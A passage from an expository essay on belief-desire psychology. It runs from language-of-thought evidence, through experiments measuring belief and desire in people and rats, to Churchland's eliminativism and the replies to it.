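- Logical symbols such as NOT, OR and IF.
- Automatic use in inference, without help from spoken language.
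- Abstract content, such as BOTTLE with no particular shape or colour.

A representation can count as language-like without having all six properties. The prediction is that they will tend to occur together, even in vision, in animals and infants, and in snap judgements, where one would least expect anything like a language.

Some of the evidence comes from object files, the visual system's temporary records of the things it is tracking. People who have seen a picture of a book can remember its colour but forget whether it was open. They also attribute features of one object, such as its colour, to another. We would expect these errors if the record consisted of separate symbols, but not if it were a single image. Seeing a picture of an apple on a moving object also helps people to recognise the word "apple" when it appears on that object, so the record seems to include something more abstract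 than a picture. Mere association doesn't explain this effect, because seeing "bread" doesn't help people to recognise "butter" in the same way.

Other experiments test for logical symbols in creatures with little or no language. In a task that Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published in 2016, an experimenter hides one reward in a pair of cups and another in a second pair, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the remaining pair may or may not. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds tend to choose the certain cup, but children of two and a half don't. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version. The natural explanation is that Griffin reasons "A or B, not A, therefore B", which requires mental symbols for OR and NOT.

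The experiments on adults bear more directly on belief. People take longer to reject "penguins fly" when it follows logically from premises they have just read, even when told to ignore logic and judge only whether the sentence is believable. In a 2021 study by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham, participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, they could conclude that he was malicious. Their automatic reactions to Ibbonif depended on which shape then appeared, whereas if attitudes were mere associations, the good word and the bad word should have cancelled out. Participants who had made a certain logical mistake on a separate question changed their reactions in line with that mistake.

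This is good evidence that people's beliefs about Ibbonif contain an "if" somewhere, and that a process sensitive to the "if" runs without deliberate effort. Rule A is such a process. However, the experiments don't show what makes IBBONIF refer to Ibbonif. Louise Antony, who defends the hypothesis in a commentary on the article, concedes that nobody yet knows how to explain content without presupposing it.

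Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery object in another commentary that the six properties are weak evidence for an inner language if other formats can have them too. They also count how many of the six appear in each area, and find four for object files and only three for automatic attitudes. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that some other formats can have the properties. Ned Block accepts much of the evidence on object files but thinks it concerns visual memory, and he argues that perception itself is more like a picture. If he is right, the inner language begins a little later in processing than its defenders suppose, which would matter much more to a theory of vision than to a theory of belief.

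In their reply, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) point out that the results could have gone against them. Psychologists once thought that people stored an object's features in memory as a single unit, and if colour and shape had always faded together, there would have been no case for separate symbols. They say they don't know why the six properties should go together. Perhaps a single mechanism underlies them, or perhaps any system that reasons about many subjects needs all of them.

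Gary Lupyan raised the simplest worry, that people would find logic much easier if their brains ran on it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that mistakes in logic come from how the mind stores and uses its sentences, not from a lack of them. That answer could excuse any failure, so it needs the kind of independent support that Pietroski and Rey asked for. Studies of young children provide some. In several tasks, three-year-olds choose at random between a container that must hold a reward and one that only might, as if they could not represent the difference. But Stephanie Alderete and Fei Xu reported in 2023 that when the choice was between two transparent gumball machines, which put less strain on memory, three-year-olds picked the right one about 90 per cent of the time.

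## What have experiments built on belief and desire achieved?

The experiments on Griffin the parrot and on gumball machines test what form thoughts take. Other researchers have assumed that people have beliefs and desires and tried to measure them, to change one and see how behaviour changes, or to predict from them who will take up exercise. If belief-desire psychology is a developing science, this work should have found things Ben didn't already know.

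### Two unknowns in every bet

Whether Ana bets on rain depends on how likely she thinks rain is and on how much she wants the prize, but an observer sees only the bet. In an essay of 1926 Frank Ramsey, after whom philosophers named the Ramsey sentence, showed how to recover both quantities from a person's choices. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, which *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* explains as one whose truth is of no consequence to the person. "The token will land red side up" will do, if the token is red on one side and blue on the other. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, illustrates the first step with a bet of $11. In pounds, and with Ana as the subject, the whole method looks like this:

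1. Ana chooses between £11 if the token lands red side up and £11 if it lands blue side up, with nothing otherwise. If she thought red more likely, she would want her money on red. Suppose she doesn't mind which bet she gets. Her degree of belief in red is then ½.
2. Let the value of getting nothing be 0 and the value of £11 be 1. (These two numbers are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer.) The bet on red is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If Ana would just as soon have £4 for certain, £4 is worth 0.5 to her.
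3. A bet that pays £11 on red and £4 on blue is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. If she would just as soon have £7 for certain, £7 is worth 0.75 to her.
4. Ana now considers a bet that pays £11 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If her degree of belief in rain is *p*, this bet is worth *p*. Suppose she would just as soon have £7. Then *p* = 0.75.

Someone who saw only the last choice could not have worked this out. If every pound were worth the same to Ana, her willingness to swap the bet for £7 would show a degree of belief of 7/11, or about 0.64. But the same choice would also fit a degree of belief of 0.9 if £7 was worth 0.9 to her.

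The American statistician Leonard Savage took the steps in a different order in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He would compare Ana's bet on rain with other bets for the same £11. If she is indifferent between winning the £11 if it rains and winning it if at least one of two throws of the token comes up red, her degree of belief in rain is 0.75, however much she values £11.

But Savage had to assume that £11 is worth as much to Ana on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose she bets on the weather exactly like someone whose degree of belief in rain is 0.6 and who values money equally on all days. She would make the same bets if her degree of belief in rain were 1/3 and money were worth three times as much to her on wet days, when she needs taxis. In both cases, a given prize on rain counts for one and a half times as much as the same prize on dry weather. A psychologist therefore cannot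 tell from any of her bets on the weather whether Ana expects rain, and has to assume something about her or find other evidence, such as what she says.

### What Davidson learned in the laboratory

Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes two early attempts at such measurements. In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee had ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen gamble for small sums by rolling dice against a poker hand. They told the players the odds and worked out from their choices what different sums were worth to each player. One undergraduate was too erratic to measure. The other students tended to be cautious with money, while the Guardsmen tended to like risk. Mosteller and Nogee then used these values to predict how the players would choose among more complicated gambles. The predictions were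 "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

Mosteller and Nogee had assumed that the players' degrees of belief matched the odds. Experiments by Ward Edwards, one of Mosteller's students, suggested that they often don't, so experimenters had to measure belief as well as value. In 1954 Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel did this at Stanford using Ramsey's method. They needed an event that their nineteen students would treat as equally likely to happen or not. A coin was unsuitable because people have feelings about heads and tails, so they made a die with one nonsense syllable on three of its faces and another on the other three. They concluded that one can measure how much people value money, and that their results supported the theory. In 1955 Davidson and Suppes tried again with seven music students and gambles for classical records. This time many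 of the choices were intransitive, as when someone prefers Bach to Mozart, Mozart to Haydn and Haydn to Bach, and no scale of values fits such choices.

Davidson drew his main lesson from a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, in which people made the same kinds of choice session after session. Without reward or feedback, they gradually became more consistent, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When Davidson treated the option a person chose more often as their real preference, he found almost no inconsistencies from the start. He could not find a formal theory to explain this and, in his words, "gave up my career as an experimental psychologist".

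Davidson also concluded that it is very easy to interpret people's choices so that they look consistent. In his later argument against strict psychological laws, he argued that interpreters must do this. Lee thinks he gave up too soon. In their book on the Stanford experiments, Davidson and Suppes had treated rationality as a simplifying assumption, like a physicist's frictionless plane, and had said that false predictions would require them to revise the model or the way they applied it. On this approach, the Carlsmith result is a discovery about how preferences settle with practice.

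Lee's reading fits the evidence better. Inconsistency might have stayed the same over six sessions, or grown as people became bored. Davidson has a point about the second finding, since counting the more frequent choice as the real preference hides much of the inconsistency. But a theory can include the fluctuation. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) began from the fact that people do not always choose the same way when nothing relevant has changed, and tested a theory of how likely a person is to choose each option.

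Davidson had another reason for doubting that choices alone could reveal what people want. A man who takes an apple rather than a pear may prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left. Davidson thought a psychologist would also need a theory of what the man's words mean. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replied that physicists face the same problem when they try to show that only a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber, and that they solve it with good experimental design. A psychologist can put the apple on the right half the time, and offer green apples. Suppes added that if Davidson were right, nobody could find out what food an animal prefers.

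### Allais's lottery

The French economist Maurice Allais found a problem with the theory that Savage had defended. Savage later set out the example as a lottery with a hundred tickets. With Allais's prizes, in millions of francs, it looks like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

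Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are about the same, 10 per cent and 11 per cent, and D's prize is five times as large. But tickets 12 to 100 give the same result in A as in B, and the same result in C as in D, so on Savage's theory they can't affect either choice. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Preferring A means that 0.11 × the value of 100 is greater than 0.10 × the value of 500 (taking the value of 0 as zero), but preferring D means that it is smaller, so no set of values is consistent with both preferences.

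In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a version with smaller imaginary prizes, in Israeli pounds. Of 72 people, 82 per cent preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When the experimenters removed a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. The effect is less reliable when the prizes are small and real, but experiments with large sums have repeatedly found it.

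Savage chose the "wrong" way when he first met the problem, and changed his mind after drawing up the tickets. That makes sense if his theory describes how people ought to choose, but it is false as a description of how they do choose. Experimenters could show this only because the theory made predictions precise enough to test. Kahneman and Tversky replaced it with a theory in which going from a 99 per cent chance to certainty matters much more to people than going from 33 to 34 per cent. Lee points out that they got round the problem of the two unknowns by telling people the odds and assuming that they believed them.

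People who choose A and D still have beliefs and desires, because the action principle does not require anyone to multiply values by probabilities. Their inconsistency follows a pattern that psychologists can describe, and we have no trouble understanding them, so interpreting people seems to require less rationality of them than decision theorists had supposed.

### A rat that goes off its pellets

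One way to test whether a desire causes an action is to change the desire, leave the belief alone, and see whether the action changes. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and received another kind whether they pressed or not. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters used injections of lithium chloride to make some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

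The rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that had learned to dislike the free ones. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have found out by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. Apparently they combined two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. This is close to what the action principle predicts for a creature that believes pressing will bring pellets and no longer wants them.

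Some experiments gave a different result. In an earlier one, rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar on an irregular schedule kept pressing after illness had put them off sugar, although they ate much less of it. Adams later found that rats pressed less if they had earned only 100 pellets before the illness, but pressed as much as before if they had earned 500. After 500 pellets, pressing seems to have become a habit, like setting off for the old office after changing jobs.

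In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used findings like these to say when an animal's behaviour deserves an explanation by belief and desire. They proposed two criteria:

- **Belief:** the animal does what it does because it has learned that this action brings about this outcome. To test this, an experimenter can change the relation between the two. Rats press less if pellets become just as likely without pressing.
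- **Desire:** if the outcome becomes less valuable to the animal, the animal performs the action less, without first having to experience the action leading to the devalued outcome.

Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the criteria for belief and desire. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, whenever a hungry chick moved towards or away from a food bowl, the bowl moved in the same direction at twice the chick's speed. The chick could eat only by walking away from the food. Chicks largely failed to learn this and went on chasing the bowl. On Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, we therefore have no grounds for saying that a chick running towards food wants it and believes that running will get it there, though most people would say so.

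Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to these demands, arguing that a chick might be sensible to keep doing what has nearly always worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit the details of such experiments, because rewarding the animal for withdrawing revives its approach. Still, an animal might have beliefs that it can't use in such an unusual setting, so failing the test is weaker evidence against beliefs than passing it is for them.

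A chain of associations could also explain Adams and Dickinson's result, with pressing reminding the rat of pellets and pellets reminding it of feeling ill. But the chain has to connect each action with its own result, because in later experiments rats learned two actions for two different foods, and when one food made them ill, they cut back on the action that had produced it. A state that tracks what an action leads to, and affects behaviour according to how much the animal wants the result, already plays much of the role that belief has in Lewis's platitudes. The experiments also require no conversation with the rats, which supports Suppes against Davidson.

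### How much do intentions predict?

Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behaviour is a form of belief-desire psychology that researchers test with questionnaires. They ask people what results they expect from, say, exercising three times a week, how good or bad those results would be, what others expect of them, and how much control they have. According to the theory, the answers predict people's intentions, and intentions together with perceived control predict what they do.

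Armitage and Conner, in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 185 studies published up to the end of 1997. The theory accounted for 39 per cent of the variance in intentions and 27 per cent in behaviour. Predicting behaviour from the questionnaire therefore gave 27 per cent less squared error than guessing the average for everybody, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. The theory accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in behaviour when people reported their own, but only 21 per cent when someone observed or recorded it, perhaps partly because people like their answers to agree with one another. In 2011 Rosemary McEachan and colleagues combined more than 200 tests in which researchers measured health behaviour some time after the questionnaire. They found 44 per cent for intentions and 19 per cent for behaviour.

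These are correlations, and a person's fitness might cause both the intention to exercise and the exercise. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by about 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour changed by about 0.36, so changing what people intend does change what they do, but only by about half as much.

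Some of the rest depends on whether people can carry out their intentions, which is the third condition in the action principle. In a meta-analysis of health behaviour, Hagger found that the link between intention and action depended on how much control people thought they had. The size of this effect varied a good deal between studies, and the analysis could not explain why.

In 2014 Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares called for psychologists to retire the theory. They objected more to claims they considered plainly false than to how much the theory leaves unexplained. According to the theory, beliefs about exercise affect behaviour only through intention and perceived control, but beliefs often predict behaviour after researchers account for intention. The theory also doesn't explain why many people form an intention and don't act on it. Ajzen rejected the call in *The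 theory of planned behaviour is alive and well* (2015), and Conner argued for adding to the theory instead in *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour* (2014).

An article in The Psychologist defends the theory by blaming many of the failed interventions on people who used it badly. Perhaps they did, but this needs evidence other than the failures themselves, just as Ben needs evidence that Ana had sprained her wrist. The article also mentions the health psychologist Jane Ogden's worry, raised in 2003, that research on the theory explores truths that hold by definition, which no result could refute.

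The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund had been making this charge against much of psychology since the 1970s. In 1978 he took Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, on which people try harder at things they think they can do, and rewrote it as 36 theorems that he claimed to prove from the ordinary meanings of words. If people want something, think they can get it by trying, and have no reason not to try, then of course they try. In Smedslund's view, testing this in an experiment is like surveying bachelors to see whether they are unmarried. If the participants don't try, we conclude that they misunderstood or didn't really want the thing.

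Smedslund is right about some of the research. If one question asks people whether they intend to exercise and another asks whether they plan to, it is no surprise when the answers agree. But we could not have arrived at the figure of 27 per cent, or learned that behaviour changes about half as much as intention, by analysing the word "intend". Nor could we have learned that way whether belief affects action only through intention, a claim that Sniehotta and his colleagues could challenge with data. And even if it is true by definition that a creature acting on a belief and a desire stops when the desire goes, someone still has to find out whether a rat pressing a lever is such a creature, which it seems to be after 100 pellets but not after 500.

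### The student and the food trucks

Psychologists have also built precise models of how Ben works out what Ana believes. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum call their approach inverse planning. A planning program starts with beliefs and desires and computes a sensible action. Their model runs such a program backwards. It starts with the action and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, to find which beliefs and desires would make that action likely.

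In an experiment reported in 2011, people watched a simple animation of a student looking for lunch. There are three kinds of food truck, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces, and a building hides one from the student. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people infer that he likes Mexican food best and that he thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

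Suppose Ben at first considers each food equally likely to be the student's favourite. A student who liked Mexican food best might take this route six times in ten. One who liked Korean food best would rarely walk past the Korean truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would rarely turn back on seeing the Lebanese truck. Suppose each of them would take this route one time in twenty. The probability that Mexican is the student's favourite then rises from 1/3 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 0.86. Across many such scenes, the model's estimates correlated at 0.90 with people's judgements of what the student wanted and at 0.76 with their judgements of what he had believed. A version in which the student already knew where the trucks were did much worse.

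These figures are impressive for a theory of how people attribute beliefs and desires, but they are not evidence that anyone has them. The student is a character on a screen, and nothing inside him corresponds to a liking for Mexican food. The model still fits people's judgements about him because it is a model of the observers. It would fit just as well if their whole way of understanding one another were mistaken, just as a good model of astrologers could predict what they will say about Leos even though astrology is false.

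### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Other experiments have cast doubt on what people say about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a survey in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Shoppers explained their choices by the knit or feel of the fabric, and none mentioned position. When the experimenters asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly all denied it.

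Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and, when asked for a reason, give one that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. Their evidence included studies in which outsiders who had only heard about an experiment gave the same explanations as its participants.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, took this further with a conjuring trick. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials it was the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they explained the choice, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings,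 though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010) reports that the trick also worked on shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea. They noticed at most a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions.

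The man chose a woman without earrings, so earrings cannot have led to his choice, and his explanation did not report the cause. This is a problem for historians, therapists and anyone else who relies on people's own explanations. Davidson's causal theory can accommodate it, because his poisoner could already be wrong about the motive he acted on. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know a good deal about what they are attending to, feeling and planning. Their claim was about why people judge and act as they do, whereas the questionnaires used to test Ajzen's theory mostly ask people what they expect and intend. Suppes had also doubted that people can say what their important decisions are based on, and took this as a reason to keep the theory of decision separate from the theory of how people talk.

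The stockings are also a special case, because the pairs were identical. Shoppers presumably chose because they wanted a good pair and believed that the survey called for a choice. But unless a shopper mistakenly thought one pair was better, no belief or desire favoured it over the others, and something else had to settle which one they picked. Choice blindness is more troubling, because the people in those experiments did seem to have a preference. If someone will defend the opposite choice a few seconds later, the preference may have been too slight to explain much. That may well be true of faces and jam, but it is harder to believe of Ana's wish to stay dry, which shows in what she does from week to week.

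### A brain that only predicts

Predictive processing theories in neuroscience pose a different challenge. They hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. Yon (2020) describes the brain on this view as a hierarchy in which higher areas embody hypotheses about activity in lower areas, and the lower areas signal any mismatch. The brain can reduce an error by revising the hypothesis, which is perception, or by making the hypothesis true, which is action. When Ana reaches for her umbrella, her brain predicts the feel of the handle in her hand, and her arm moves until the prediction is right.

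This account contains predictions and errors but apparently no desires. If it is correct and complete, desire seems to have no counterpart in the brain. Yon and co-authors, including Cecilia Heyes, take this as a reason to doubt that the theory is complete. People often want what they don't expect, such as winning the lottery, and expect what they don't want, as when Ana forgets her umbrella, sees the clouds and expects to get soaked. If her brain acted only to fulfil its expectations, she would have no reason to avoid the rain.

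In *Beyond desire*, the philosopher Andy Clark replies that the worry is misplaced. He argues that desires are real and consist of webs of prior "beliefs" that shape the brain's predictions. He puts "beliefs" in quotation marks because they are assumptions built into the system, not things Ana would assert.

Some of the mathematical models show how this could work. They contain one set of probabilities for what will happen after each action and another, called preferences, for the outcomes the agent is disposed to bring about. Suppose the preferences give staying dry a probability of 0.9 and getting wet 0.1, and the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain. Each action is scored by the average logarithm of the preferred probability of its outcomes (leaving out a further term for what the agent might learn). Taking the umbrella keeps the agent dry and scores ln 0.9, or about −0.11. Leaving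 it scores 0.4 × ln 0.9 + 0.6 × ln 0.1, or about −1.42. The agent therefore takes the umbrella, while the probability it assigns to rain stays at 60 per cent throughout.

The modellers call the 0.9 a probability, but it plays the same role as the scores for a dry walk in Putnam's automaton, so by Lewis's standard it is a desire. Clark's side therefore has the better argument about whether predictive theories can accommodate desire. But the model succeeds because it keeps two sets of numbers separate, so it gives little support to the idea that the brain needs only one kind of state.

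Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats suggests a way to test whether real brains represent belief and desire separately. Making a rat ill after it eats the pellets should change how much it wants them without changing what it expects the lever to produce. If neuroscientists found that the illness always weakened the desire and the expectation together, because a single state carried both, that would count against the distinction between belief and desire, at least in rats.

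## Could belief-desire psychology be a false theory?

Experiments on rats might show that a single state plays the roles of both belief and desire. In 1981 Churchland raised a much larger possibility, that nothing in rats or people corresponds to either word. On his version of this view, called eliminativism, everyday psychology is so defective that a completed neuroscience will replace it instead of showing how brains realise beliefs and desires. He thinks everyday psychology is quite probably false, but claims only that his arguments show we should take that possibility seriously.

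### Is it a theory at all?

A practice can't be false, so Churchland first has to show that everyday psychology is an empirical theory. He points out that common sense has contained theories before. People once assumed that a moving object comes to rest when nothing pushes it, and hardly anyone saw this as a theory until it was clear that it was wrong.

He also thinks that treating everyday psychology as a theory solves an old puzzle about how Ben can know that Ana has a mind. Ben can't observe her belief that it will rain. But the hypothesis that she has one, together with his generalisations about belief, predicts her behaviour better than any rival he knows of, and that is reason enough to accept it. Ben needn't generalise from his own case, so a Martian with a very different mind could reach the same conclusion about her.

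This seems to leave out Ana's own evidence, since she can apparently just notice that she believes it will rain. Churchland replies that she is applying learned concepts to her inner states, and her judgement is only as good as those concepts. Similarly, people were once certain that they could see a sphere of stars turning round them at night, though no such sphere exists.

Bogdan (2015) rejects the first step. He holds that commonsense psychology is a social practice of collecting, using and sharing information about one another, not an early theory of how the mind works. If so, it makes no claims about the mind's design for neuroscientists to refute. But eliminativists could still deny that beliefs exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out, cherubs presumably don't belong to any explanatory theory either, and that is no reason to think they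 might exist. An eliminativist needs to claim only that something must meet certain requirements to count as a belief, and that nothing comes close to meeting them.

### What Ben can't explain

Churchland first objects that everyday psychology leaves most of the mind unexplained. Ben can explain why Ana set her alarm, but not why she spends a third of her life asleep. He also can't explain mental illness, memory, visual illusions, differences in intelligence, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. Churchland admits that these failures don't show the theory to be false, but he thinks they show that it is superficial. They also lead him to suspect that much of its success comes from people applying it selectively and forcing their interpretations.

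Churchland thinks the theory has particular trouble explaining learning. If learning is storing and rearranging beliefs, a child must be able to form and store beliefs before learning anything, but he thinks children have to learn that skill. Fodor can reply that the inner language is innate. The rats that stopped working for pellets after illness also suggest that an animal can learn what an action leads to without first learning a language.

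Horgan and Woodward (1985) reply to the general charge in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, arguing that nobody can say in advance which phenomena a theory ought to explain together. Early students of optics often had to account for facts that belong to the physiology or psychology of vision, and this held their work back. Eighteenth-century critics complained that Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry explained how substances form compounds but not why metals are shiny. Likewise, a theory of why people act need not explain sleep. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have developed detailed theories of vision, memory and learning using concepts recognisably like belief and judgement.

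This is a good answer for sleep and for catching balls, but some items on Churchland's list are about action, so a defender of belief-desire psychology can't reply that they lie outside its subject. A man with severe depression may want to get better, believe that getting out of bed would help, be physically able to do it, and still stay in bed all day. Ben can say that some other desire must have been stronger, but that excuse needs independent support.

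### Has it stood still since Sophocles?

Churchland's second charge is that the theory's history is one of "retreat, infertility, and decadence". People once explained most of nature by attributing mental states to it. They thought the wind could be angry and the river generous, and they made sacrifices to change the wind's or the river's mind. Over the last two or three thousand years, people have come to apply such explanations literally only to human beings and the higher animals. Churchland says we are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was.

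People once used beliefs and desires to explain the wind and the rivers, and stopped when they found that the theory didn't work there. That may count in the theory's favour. Heyes and Dickinson were testing where the theory applies, more carefully, when they asked whether a chick that runs towards food wants it.

Horgan and Woodward doubt that the theory has stayed the same, even as applied to people. They suggest that Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to explain behaviour by lasting character traits, while their descendants more often cite the situation and are readier to mention unconscious motives. They present this as a plausible conjecture, but their comparison of Jane Austen's novels with John Barth's is not much evidence for it.

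Their other replies are stronger. Ben uses the laws he has to explain particular events, as a detective does, rather than trying to discover new ones, so his failure to improve them tells us little about whether they are true. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot, or that a camel died for lack of water, and nobody concludes that they were wrong. These examples show that some folk beliefs about causes have survived very well, which also weakens the Churchlands' argument that folk psychology is probably radically mistaken because folk physics and folk biology were.

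Horgan and Woodward also object to judging scientific theories by Ben's record. Ordinary ideas of pushing and pulling have hardly changed either, but that is no reason to doubt a sophisticated physics of forces. Psychologists have extended the everyday framework into theories that make surprising predictions, some of which experiments have confirmed. The scientific record includes the work on choice and on rats, as well as the failures of the Theory of Planned Behaviour. The charge of stagnation may be fair to Ben, but it doesn't apply to the sciences that use his vocabulary.

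### Does it have to reduce to neuroscience?

Churchland gives most weight to his third charge. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, which already explains much about how we sense and move. Belief and desire have no place in this account, and he sees no sign that they will get one. He compares their position to that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

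To reduce one theory to another, scientists ideally match each important term of the old theory with an expression in the new one, then show that the translated laws follow from the new theory. For example, matching temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules allows physicists to derive the gas law, at least approximately. Reducing everyday psychology to neuroscience would require matching "believes that it will rain" with some neural description and then deriving the action principle.

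Horgan and Woodward agree that this is unlikely ever to happen, since the theory is at least twenty-five centuries old and wasn't designed to match the terms of modern science. But they deny that the theory would therefore be false. If Davidson's anomalous monism is right, Ana's beliefs are brain events that cause her actions, even though no laws connect kinds of belief with kinds of brain event. Horgan and Woodward find it very odd that Churchland never mentions this view, and they call his argument fallacious.

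A theory can be true without reducing to neuroscience, but Davidson's view is no evidence that belief-desire psychology is true. An alchemist could likewise say that every action of mercury's spirit in a lump of metal is identical with some physical event in the metal, although no law connects spirits with physics. That would make alchemy compatible with physics without giving anyone a reason to believe in spirits. Evidence that people have beliefs has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments in which changing what people or animals expect changes what they do.

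### The alchemist's defence

Functionalists argue that belief won't reduce to neuroscience because physically different states can play its causal role. Churchland responds with an analogy to alchemy.

Some alchemists held that four spirits, mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, give matter its properties. They thought that mercury made metals shiny and able to melt, that sulphur accounted for other features of metals and their ores, and that each metal was mostly a combination of the two. On this theory, an alchemist's skill lay in helping the right spirits mature. The theory made some sense of what alchemists did, but they owed their limited success to craft they had learned as apprentices. Dennett's cooks likewise owed their success to craft, since their theory of searing was wrong.

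Then Lavoisier and John Dalton developed a chemistry of elements and atoms. The spirits didn't match anything in it, because the old theory sorted substances in ways that cut across the new one. In reality chemists dropped the spirits. Churchland imagines that alchemy had survived a little longer and had found a clever defender, who argued as follows:

1. To be "ensouled by mercury" is to be in a functional state. A substance is in that state if it reflects light, melts when heated, combines with substances in the same state, and so on.
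2. The other three spirits are functional states too, and what each one does depends on which of the others are present.
3. Physically different materials can be in these states, so alchemy describes a level of organisation that no theory of atoms can capture.
4. Alchemy may need tidying up, but chemistry can't replace it.

This alchemist can even claim to make gold in several ways, provided "gold" means anything with enough of gold's familiar properties. He no longer has to believe in immaterial souls, and he never has to admit that his theory is wrong. Churchland says a similar defence would save phlogiston and the four humours of medieval medicine.

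The story shows that defining a theory's states by their causal roles provides no evidence for the theory. Someone could have given the same defence of whatever inner states our ancestors happened to believe in. So a functionalist can't show that there are beliefs by saying that belief is a functional state. The question is whether Ana has states that play the relevant roles, and whether those roles are the ones that matter in explaining what she does.

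It doesn't show that belief is like the spirit of mercury, or that no functional description of the mind is correct. Churchland says explicitly that the true account of thinking may be functional, but he claims it will resemble everyday psychology about as much as chemistry resembles alchemy.

Not every functionalist protects everyday psychology from evidence in this way. Churchland acknowledges that Fodor treats the best functional description of people as something to discover, but complains that Fodor sees nothing fundamentally wrong with the everyday one. Under Lewis's definition, neuroscientists could also find that Ana has no beliefs. The imaginary alchemist rules out such a refutation by counting anything with the right surface properties as a success.

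Churchland also compares the search for artificial intelligence to the search for artificial gold. Physicists can now make real gold in tiny quantities because they understand what gold is. He expects people to make real intelligence one day too, but warns that imitating its outward signs may be the wrong way to do it.

### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Churchland describes some possible futures to make a world without belief-desire psychology easier to imagine. In one, neuroscientists find that a person's state of mind is like a solid in a space of four or five dimensions, and that the sentences people assert are its one-dimensional shadows. The shadows carry some information about the solid, which is why people can communicate by talking, but the laws that govern the mind apply only to the solid.

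In another scenario, engineers connect people's brains directly. The bundle of nerves joining the two halves of a brain has about 200 million fibres. Even if each fibre carried only one bit a second, the bundle would carry at least 400,000 times as much information per second as spoken English, which carries fewer than 500 bits. People joined by a similar link might give up sentences, along with the idea that minds contain attitudes to propositions.

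Many philosophers think no such future is possible, because eliminativism undermines itself. Churchland puts their argument roughly like this:

1. "There are no beliefs" is meaningless noise unless the person who says it is expressing a belief.
2. If it is true, nobody has any beliefs to express.
3. So if it is true, it is meaningless noise, and meaningless noise isn't true.
4. Therefore it isn't true.

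He replies that the first step relies on the theory under dispute. It explains how words get their meaning by citing beliefs, and someone who thinks there are no beliefs will expect a different explanation. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century many people thought that a vital spirit distinguished living things from dead ones. They could have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit refutes himself, because if he is right he has no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words mean nothing.

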